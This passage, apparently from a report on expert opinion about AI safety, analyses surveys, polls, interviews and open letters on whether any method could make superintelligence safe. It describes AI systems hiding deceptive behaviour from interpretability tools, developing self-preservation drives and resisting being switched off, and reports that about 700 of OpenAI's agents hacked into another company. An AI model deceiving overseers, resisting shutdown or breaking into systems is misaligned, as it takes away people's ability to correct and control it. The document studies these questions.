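- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

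O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give each area a "promise" score out of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both statements. The table shows the top-ranked area and several from the routes described earlier.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 1 |
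| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 4 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 15 |
| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 32 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 45 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 47 |
| Formal verification | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 54 |

Iterated distillation and amplification breaks hard tasks into easier ones and uses weaker AI systems to train stronger successors. The list has no separate entry for automated alignment research, and this is the closest item to it.

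The ranking is fragile because so few people rated each area. Only three rated the importance of the top area, and if a fourth had given it a 3, it would have dropped to a tie for fourth place. Respondents may also have favoured their own work, since O'Brien and colleagues invited many of them for having published on these subjects. Nobody can check whether they did, because the survey was anonymous.

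Raters agreed most about evaluating and monitoring AI, and disagreed most about how to make it safe. Scores varied least for research on detecting hidden abilities in models, which had 16 raters and an average variance of 0.29 across the two statements. They varied most for verifiable and robust architectures, with a variance of 2.80. The survey described this area to respondents as including guaranteed safe AI, and the area's examples were papers by Dalrymple, Bengio and their colleagues.

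The 12 raters disagreed about the importance of verifiable architectures. Most thought that success in this area would greatly reduce severe harm, while a quarter or a third thought that it wouldn't. The average score of 3.92 doesn't show this split, but the published average and variance fit only two sets of scores. Either eight people gave it 5, three gave it 2 and one gave it 1, or seven gave it 5, two gave it 4, one gave it 2 and two gave it 1. In both cases, nobody chose the middle of the scale.

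Specialists may agree more about evaluation than about how to design a safe system because both optimists and pessimists about current training methods can want tests for dangerous abilities. Such a design appeals mainly to people who share its assumptions about how AI will develop.

Respondents can rate a method as highly important without thinking it would be enough. Someone who thinks debate would cut the risk of severe harm from 20% to 12% could strongly agree that it is important, yet expect most of the risk to remain. The statement also covers accidents that kill a little over 100 people, so respondents could give a method a 5 for preventing those even if it would do nothing to control a superintelligence.

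Tractability is an even weaker guide to whether a route would work. It measures what $10 million could achieve in two years, so a sound method that needed $1 billion and a decade might score badly. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition disadvantages such long-term research. Research can also make measurable progress for years without ever solving the problem.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or more on both statements. O'Brien and colleagues see this as broad optimism about useful research. But the 52 may have rated different areas highly, and they could do so without thinking any area would be enough.

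### The polls on alignment controversies

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group that wants AI to show compassion to all sentient beings, ran two rounds of online polls in 2026. In June, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how far they agreed with several statements. One was that robust alignment requires some alignment work during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

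This question is nearly about how to build superintelligence safely, but it covers what alignment needs, not what would be enough. The answers are also hard to interpret. Brazilek explained that people should disagree if they thought either that later training was sufficient or that alignment needed an entirely new approach. An optimist about current methods and someone who thinks they will all fail would therefore give the same answer. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, commented that he did not expect "any current alignment approach" to work.

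Another statement was that research undervalues aligning AI to specific values relative to controlling it. Dawn Drescher, a researcher at Impartial Priorities, saw control as a stopgap that could provide a few extra years. Another commenter called control a waste of time. Both were judging the value of control, not choosing between complete routes to safe superintelligence.

*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) followed in July with 15 new statements. This time a panel of researchers answered most of them privately before the public vote. CaML announced 15 panellists in one version of the post, but its published comparison, *What is the alignment community thinking*, lists 14. Forum members cast 1,444 votes, about 96 per statement. Anyone with an account could vote, so many of the voters may not work on AI safety.

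Every leading developer's plans include interpretability. In the public vote, however, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which try to reverse-engineer a neural network. The panel was split, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. One panellist thought hiding would be difficult if developers took reasonable precautions, unless a model had a great deal of influence over training, for example by training its own successor. Automated alignment research could give models that kind of influence.

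The 84% figure reflects a judgement about one tool over a short period. CaML asked respondents to read predictions as covering roughly the next two years unless otherwise stated. Respondents could also agree and still think interpretability would be valuable alongside other safeguards.

The comparison between panel and public is weak evidence of what specialists think, because the panel was so unusual. Howie Lempel, a commenter, counted about five of the 14 panelists who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, and another who focused on astronomical suffering. CaML accepted this criticism as fair, but thought it useful to include people who had considered these subjects deeply. Many of the polls were about the same subjects. The strongest agreement in the public vote, at 89%, was that compassion should be among the traits that alignment promotes, which sets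 a goal but doesn't specify a method.

Vague wording was also a problem. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined its terms. A different respondent changed an answer considerably after learning what the statement meant. CaML also couldn't tell whether a vote in the middle came from someone with a settled neutral view or someone who had no idea.

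### Older surveys and interviews

The clearest survey question about whether alignment research is succeeding comes from AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), which reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers. The company, which does its own alignment research, recruited almost all of them through posts on two online forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, although 18% said they were helping to lead an alignment organisation.

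These researchers generally did not think that current alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and they doubted that it covered the full range of plausible approaches. This is the closest any of the surveys comes to the insufficiency claim, but it is not the same claim. For example, a researcher who expects AGI in five years might think that an existing method would work with ten more years of effort. That researcher would say the field was not on track, while believing that it already had a good enough method.

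The researchers were more optimistic when AE Studio asked about significant progress before AGI. They were also more optimistic about this than they expected their colleagues to be. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought that other alignment researchers did. Because the researchers misjudged their colleagues' views on both questions, an expert's impression of what the field thinks is a poor substitute for a survey. This is a reason to be careful with CeSIA's statement that safety researchers agree on the need for a new solution.

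Respondents were much better at predicting how their colleagues would rank research directions. They favoured evaluations and interpretability most, followed by methods such as removing deception and adjusting trained models, then having AI solve alignment. They were least enthusiastic about theoretical work, including provably safe designs and corrigibility. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents also preferred practical evaluation to theory. AE Studio warns against abandoning theory because of this ranking, and suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quicker and easier to measure. AE Studio has an interest in that argument, since it favours neglected approaches.

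Interviews can show why people hold their views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, draws on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer looked for a range of opinions, backgrounds and seniority, but also people who were easy to reach. Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger took part. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to be interviewed.

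One question came unusually close to asking how AI could be made safe. The interviewer asked people to imagine that AI would have caused an existential catastrophe if the safety community had not prevented it, and to say what the community had done. Seven people emphasised regulation, and eight emphasised technical solutions. Of those eight, five pointed to thorough safety tests and four to scalable oversight. These are minimum figures, because the interviewer did not raise every subject with everyone.

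Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular answer when the interviewer asked which work would reduce existential risk most. Six people favoured it and two spoke against it. Hubinger said that it was "hard to imagine succeeding without it", because he doubted that other methods could rule out deception. He was claiming that interpretability is probably necessary, not that it would be enough. After the interviews, the interviewer thought the field was more divided on important questions than outsiders might suppose.

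Specialists agree far more about precautions. In 2023, for *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sent 92 experts 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. They selected the experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for their knowledge and availability, and 51 responded.

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement. Support reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous abilities and outside audits. The statement with the most opposition was that companies should not release models far more capable than any existing one, and only 16.2% of respondents disagreed with it.

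One popular statement was that companies should use state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques. People who favour rival methods can all accept this because it doesn't specify a technique. The named participants included Stuart Russell and Rohin Shah (the lead author of DeepMind's plan), who favour quite different ways of making AI safe. Nobody disagreed with another statement, that companies should publish their alignment strategies, but people can agree with it without thinking the strategies will work.

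The sample wasn't very independent. Of the 33 participants who let GovAI publish their names, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. Still, respondents from AI companies supported the practices more strongly than those from universities or civil society, which is reassuring because the companies would have to carry them out.

### How the results fit the four claims

| Claim | Closest evidence | Why it falls short or fits |
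|---|---|---|
| Minimal claim: a superintelligence nobody builds can't cause harm | Over 60% of AE Studio's alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development | No organiser asked about this claim, and support for a pause also depends on its costs and on whether it would work |
| Insufficiency claim: no method known today is enough | AE Studio's researchers generally thought alignment was not on track; 84% of voters in CaML's poll expected deceptive AI to evade interpretability tools | The results concern the pace of research and the limits of one tool, so they support the claim only indirectly |
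| Practice agreement: some precautions or research areas are worthwhile | Schuett and colleagues found 85.2% average support for 50 practices; O'Brien and colleagues found the closest agreement on evaluation and monitoring | The results fit this claim directly |
| Route consensus: most experts think one named route would be enough | Six of 17 interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* favoured interpretability; summit attendees disputed automated alignment research | Respondents discussed priorities or promise, not whether a route would be enough |

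The people in these samples have overlapping outlooks, and some may have answered more than one survey. AE Studio and CaML, for example, both recruited through two discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, so similar answers in their surveys aren't fully independent evidence.

No survey organiser asked whether a particular route would be enough to make superintelligence safe, so specialists who prefer different routes might still accept one of them as adequate. O'Brien and colleagues did ask raters to score the importance of verifiable architectures, assuming that researchers had solved the area's core problems and applied the solutions. Three or four of the 12 raters still denied that this would significantly reduce severe harm. Unless they doubted that AI would cause severe harm at all, they could hardly have thought the route enough to make a superintelligence safe,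 so at most eight or nine raters could have considered it sufficient. Those eight or nine gave high scores, but they may have thought only that the work would help.

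## Surveys of AI researchers at large

Most people who publish on AI work on problems other than safety, so surveys of them, some with thousands of respondents, are a useful check on the views of self-selected safety specialists. Some of these researchers doubt that there is a control problem to solve, which is a more basic disagreement than the one over which route would work.

### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

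*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their views on existential risk from AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

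Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows six of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average score for each group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
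| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
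| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The safety researchers' averages fit a group of only seven people, so they are a rough guide at best.

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Respondents who leaned towards the first, "AI as controllable tool", saw AI as software without goals of its own that people can switch off, and thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who leaned towards the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and gain control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The first group tended to want AGI sooner.

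The clusters are fairly loose. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Some respondents held parts of both views. If 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least 20% must have thought both. A person can consistently take a risk seriously and think others exaggerate it.

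Someone who firmly holds the tool view would probably reject the insufficiency claim, because they would think ordinary engineering and an off switch are enough. But that wouldn't mean they endorse debate, Scientist AI or any other route that safety specialists propose.

One reply to the tool view is that an AI might resist being switched off, which is the problem that corrigibility research tries to solve. Another is that people hand over more and more power as AI automates the economy and society, as David Krueger, a reviewer for the AI Safety Index, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If hospitals, banks and armies all depended on an AI system, switching it off could do serious harm even if the system had no wish to stay on.

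The strongest agreement in Field's survey, at 77%, was on what researchers should care about, not on whether any method is enough.

### How well researchers know the arguments

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some basic ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. At least 37% had heard of it, since the other 63% had either never heard of it or heard only the name.

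Scalable oversight is central to the developers' plans, but 58% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Many respondents would therefore be guessing if asked whether it would be enough to make superintelligence safe. AI is a broad field, and good researchers can be unfamiliar with parts of it. For example, 41% had never heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model used in machine learning, or knew only the name.

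Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism about AI risk. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The more familiar group also includes safety researchers, who need to know such terms for their work.

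An experiment in the same survey tested whether reading would change people's minds. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts: Stuart Russell on alignment, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because five minutes of reading teaches people little about a subject and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text.

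### What AI Impacts asked about alignment

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run the largest surveys of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey. AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people responded. To keep the survey short, it gave most questions to a random subset of respondents.

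One set of questions began with Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents then judged the problem in three ways:

- **Importance:** 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field.
- **Difficulty:** 57% thought it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI.
- **Value:** they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

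Researchers may consider a problem important but not especially worth working on for several reasons. Some may think it is too early, and in Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. A problem can also be so hard that current work on it achieves very little. Some researchers may also think that nobody can usefully study how to align advanced AI before knowing what it will look like.

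The difficulty question is the closest to the insufficiency claim, but it only compares alignment with other problems. A researcher could think alignment is unusually hard but that somebody has already found a good enough method. Another could think it is no harder than other AI problems but still unsolved, as many of them are.

Respondents agreed more about research priorities. Seventy per cent said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does now. This is agreement about what to do, but the survey defined safety research very broadly. Its examples included making AI easier to interpret, formal verification, policy research and research on long-term existential risk. Some respondents saw a version that also mentioned reducing bias, so a researcher who cares only about fair lending decisions and one who fears human extinction could both have said "more".

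Respondents were much less hopeful about understanding AI. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices. This is discouraging for any plan that relies on reading a model's reasoning, although developers may have better tools than users.

Grace and colleagues listed 11 traits that at least some leading AI systems might have in 2043. Most respondents (82%) thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, but they were less sure that AI would seek power. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent rated below an even chance. The agent view in Field's survey depends heavily on this trait, so the larger survey also suggests that AI researchers are divided about that view.

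### Faster or slower

Grace and colleagues asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Fewer chose the extremes, with 16% choosing "much faster" and 5% "much slower".

Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. They could therefore choose slower progress without worrying that a rival company or country would get ahead. Support for one country slowing down alone would presumably be lower.

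Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. This doesn't show that researchers became more cautious between the two surveys, because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher who likes the current speed, or even wants it somewhat faster, can still oppose the maximum possible speed.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The respondents had all published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer-reviewed. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so the difference from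 the 35% in 2023 does not show that support for a slowdown had grown.

### Expecting a different kind of AI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 researchers for a March 2025 report. Of these, 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most also opposed halting AGI research until people could be sure of controlling AGI. These answers are fairly consistent, because a halt seems less urgent to someone who thinks the field is not close to AGI. Respondents may also have objected to stopping useful research, and their opposition to a halt doesn't imply that anyone knows how to control AGI.

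The other surveys found similar doubts. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26% thought current methods might be enough and 19% thought they were. However, 22% said that AGI already existed, so at least three people must have believed this without saying that current methods were enough to reach it. This suggests that some respondents found the questions confusing or answered carelessly.

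These doubts affect what researchers think of safety methods, because many such methods are designed around today's models. Chain-of-thought monitoring requires a system that writes out its reasoning, and mechanistic interpretability requires a neural network whose parts researchers can examine. These methods might not apply to a superintelligence built on some other design. Debate is less tied to one design, since it only requires systems that can argue in terms people understand.

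A researcher might see a 25% chance that superintelligence will come from today's methods. She might think scalable oversight has an 80% chance of being enough if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't, which makes about a 28% chance overall. In a survey, she would say that scalable oversight probably won't be enough, although she expects it to work on the kind of AI it was designed for.

Two researchers might both give scalable oversight a 28% chance of being enough, but probably offer very different advice. One doubts that superintelligence will come from today's methods, and might want research into safety methods for other kinds of AI. The other is certain that it will come from today's methods, and so has a strong reason to want companies to stop scaling them. To tell the two apart, a survey would have to ask whether each safety method would be enough *if* developers reached superintelligence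 by extending current methods.

This could also make specialists and the wider field appear to disagree about safety when they really disagree about where AI is heading. The safety researchers in Field's survey scored 3.57 on whether existing methods can produce AGI, compared with 2.40 for academics. There were only seven safety researchers, so the gap may not be reliable, but it makes sense because people who expect today's models to become extremely capable have more reason to work on making them safe.

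### Who responds, and how wording changes the answers

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 completed its survey, which is normal for a large survey of experts. The results could be misleading if the other 85% think differently. For example, if 70% of respondents want more safety research but only half of the others do, the true figure for the field is 53%.

Grace and colleagues described the survey vaguely in their emails, so that people worried about AI wouldn't be especially likely to respond, and offered $50 to attract people with no strong interest in the subject. The later journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the more worried researchers within each group could still have been more likely to take part.

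The survey's best-known and most disputed result is the median respondent's estimate of a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts defends the result in its *FAQ*, noting that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes of this kind, and that the four versions of the question produced similar medians. This is a good answer to the charge that one badly worded question produced the 5%, but it doesn't address possible bias in who chose to take part.

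The wording of the question made some difference. The median estimate was 5% when Grace and colleagues asked about future AI advances causing human extinction or disempowerment, and 10% when they asked another group about human *inability to control* advanced AI causing the same outcome. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The average was also higher for the second question, at 19.4% compared with 16.2%, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large in groups of this size. Mentioning loss of control may have helped people imagine how a disaster could happen.

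A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, existential threat was not what concerned them. This result is compatible with the other survey's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction. A researcher can give that estimate and still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening.

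Of the AI Impacts respondents who answered another question, 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently take the risk seriously but think the public worries about it for the wrong reasons.

### Answers overtaken by events

Researchers' forecasts can change quickly. In 2022, the combined forecast of AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. Respondents in 2023 also expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that AI was already answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

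Views about risk changed much less than forecasts about dates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The medians for the two extinction questions that appeared in both years stayed at 5% and 10%, and the share who wanted more safety research rose only slightly. But on a broader question about the effects of advanced AI, the average chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Answers about alignment may therefore stay useful for longer than forecasts about dates.

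AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its title sums up the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". They gave their answers before the summer of 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company. A researcher who thought that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI might now be less sure. But new evidence doesn't always make people more worried, as Dalrymple's lower estimate of extinction risk shows.

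Some prominent researchers were still unconvinced in September 2026. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that an AI could easily create a virus to wipe out humanity, because every ingredient, temperature and step has to be right. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, however, thought a much smarter AI might trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

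Xing's objection to that scenario is strong. But a researcher could accept it and still doubt that people could control a superintelligence, because an AI could escape human control without being able to kill everyone.

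## What experts have signed together

A joint statement lists only the people who accept its wording, whereas a survey also counts those who disagree. A thousand signatures could therefore come from most of a field or from a small part of it. Signatures have an advantage over survey answers because each person has chosen to endorse a particular text, usually by name. But people can sign the same text for very different reasons, and organisers often choose wording that allows for this.

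### Two letters from 2023

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk was among those who signed. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that David Krueger had initiated. According to the statement, the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction, just as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all signed it.

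To sign the March letter, a person had to want a particular policy at a particular time. The May statement required much less. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sign it, as could someone who thinks existing alignment methods only need more money and someone who thinks no method will ever work. The signers agreed that reducing the risk is worthwhile, which is about the weakest form of agreement on practice.

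In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi recalls that he declined to sign the March letter but was happy to sign the one in May. He now thinks the first letter weakened the second, because opponents have since used the first to suggest that anyone worried about AI wants an immediate pause.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* want a ban on developing superintelligence that lasts until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The demand for scientific consensus is a consensus condition, a rule that keeps a ban in force until experts broadly agree that the activity is safe.

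This condition is stricter than route consensus in one way and looser in another. If nearly all experts agreed that a certain design would be enough, but half of them expected companies to skip it because it was slow and expensive, they would have a route consensus but no consensus that superintelligence *will* be done safely. On the other hand, ten experts who each preferred a different method could all expect a safe outcome, and so meet the condition, if each expected developers to pick that expert's favourite.

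Signing also implies that the signer thinks there is no consensus yet, because it would make little sense to demand a ban until there is a consensus if one already existed. But a signer need not think that existing methods are insufficient. A researcher who was sure she had found a good enough method could still sign because she hadn't yet convinced her colleagues.

The organisers didn't specify which scientists must agree, how many, or who would measure public support, details that affect whether the condition is workable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, thinks experts and legislators can settle these later. As Zvi reports, he argued that people could rightly call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and now works at OpenAI, replied that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

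Even the definition of superintelligence varies. The petition's introduction describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the threshold is "most" tasks. An AI that beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would be a superintelligence under the press release's definition but not the petition's.

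### Who signed, and how they read it

The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The total had passed 50,000 when the newsletter came out and has since reached 71,390, including 5,000 who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. Members of the public could sign, so the total doesn't show how many AI researchers agree.

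The signatories who commented in the press release don't all read the text the same way. Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Tegmark says "experts want to ban it". Bengio wants scientists to work out how to advance safely towards superintelligence, while the actor Stephen Fry sees no need for it and thinks it would be uncontrollable by definition.

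All four can sign because the conditions are a minimum. The prohibition is "not lifted before" they hold, so someone like Fry could sign and still want it to continue after scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe.

### Who declined

Tegmark reports in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign, and none did. He adds that someone at one of the top companies told him they would have signed if they hadn't feared for their career.

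An OpenAI employee replied in the online discussion that he didn't expect colleagues to suffer for signing, and he encouraged those who agreed with the statement to do so. He wouldn't sign it himself because he found it vague and hard to put into practice. He argued that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence and no clear line between working on superintelligence and working on AI in general. He also expected a prohibition to drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which he thought would be terrible for safety.

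Another commenter answered that the statement doesn't mention laws, and that voluntary standards have worked in other areas, such as preventing email abuse. This partly answers the complaint about vagueness, since a norm can work with looser wording than a law. It is a weaker answer to the worry about secrecy, because a company willing to hide its work from regulators would presumably also ignore a norm.

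Others objected to only one of the two conditions. One commenter would gladly have signed if the statement had asked only for scientific consensus. He distrusted the demand for public support, noting that smallpox vaccination and seat-belt laws were once unpopular. Ball told his critics that he objected to waiting until superintelligence was "proven safe", because he couldn't see how existing research would continue. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had called for never building it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed and had assumed that the organisers added the safety condition as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball.

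### What the poll asked

Along with the statement, the institute published *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults that the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted online between 29 September and 5 October. According to the press release, 64% wanted no one to build superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe and under control, and 5% supported the status quo.

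The 64% combines two answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of respondents thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34% thought developers should go ahead only after confirming that it could be controlled and made safe. Adding these together is a fair way to show how many people oppose building it before it is safe, but only 34% chose an answer like the petition's. Neither Bryson Gillette nor Transformer mentions scientific agreement in describing that answer, so respondents may have had another kind of confirmation in mind, such as a government test.

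The 5% also covers only respondents who wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Bryson Gillette groups them with people who would leave development to normal business processes, which brings the total to 16% of the sample. Many people would call that second position the status quo too, so support for the status quo could be anywhere between 5% and 16%. When Tegmark says that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", he counts everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, including people with no clear view.

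Respondents read a short description of superhuman AI and rated possible benefits and risks before giving an overall opinion. The description covered both sides, but it may have shaped the views of people who had never thought about the subject. Some respondents who worked in AI must also have supported conflicting approaches, because 52% of that group favoured unrestricted development and even more favoured heavy regulation, the group's most popular option.

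Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain the opposition. Of the respondents who knew most about what current AI can do, 72% thought that superhuman AI should be delayed or never built, compared with 49% of those who knew least. The poll is relevant to the petition's demand for public support, but it can't show whether scientists agree, since the respondents were ordinary adults.

### Tegmark's two camps

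Tegmark believes the 2025 statement divides the AI safety community into two camps, both of which signed the 2023 statement. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They think somebody will inevitably build it, because of capitalism, weak regulation or competition with China, so their own company or country should get there first. People in Camp B don't want anyone to race, and only they could sign the 2025 statement. In Tegmark's account, Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B favours binding standards like those for medicines.

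Signing is good evidence that someone belongs to Camp B, but declining is much weaker evidence that someone belongs to Camp A. The OpenAI employee who feared secret development, the commenter who distrusted polls and the person worried about his career all had other reasons to decline. One commenter who leaned towards Camp A gave reasons that Tegmark's description leaves out. He thought that campaigners had no realistic plan for enforcing an international ban, and that people could learn from systems just short of superintelligence. The second reason is similar to Garriga-Alonso's hope that developers will learn from their mistakes.

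The commenter Raemon objected that dividing people into two camps hides an important difference between those who would never build superintelligence and those who would wait until it can be built safely. Others replied that both groups belong in Camp B and would give the same advice for now, since neither wants companies to race. One of them noted that the campaign groups ControlAI, PauseAI and Stop AI all want a moratorium but disagree about what should follow it.

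The difference matters more for technical research than for the next few years of campaigning. People who would accept a safe superintelligence have a reason to fund alignment research during a ban and to care whether it succeeds. Those who think no method could work, or who oppose building superintelligence even if it were safe, have little reason to want experts to agree on a route. Both groups can sign the same petition, so the organisers can't tell from the signatures how many of their supporters would ever accept lifting the ban.

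### The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

Researchers have also negotiated longer texts. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. They came from universities, AI developers, governments and civil society. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) builds on existing lists of priorities, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It was revised over several rounds of comments and aims to "synthesise points of broad consensus".

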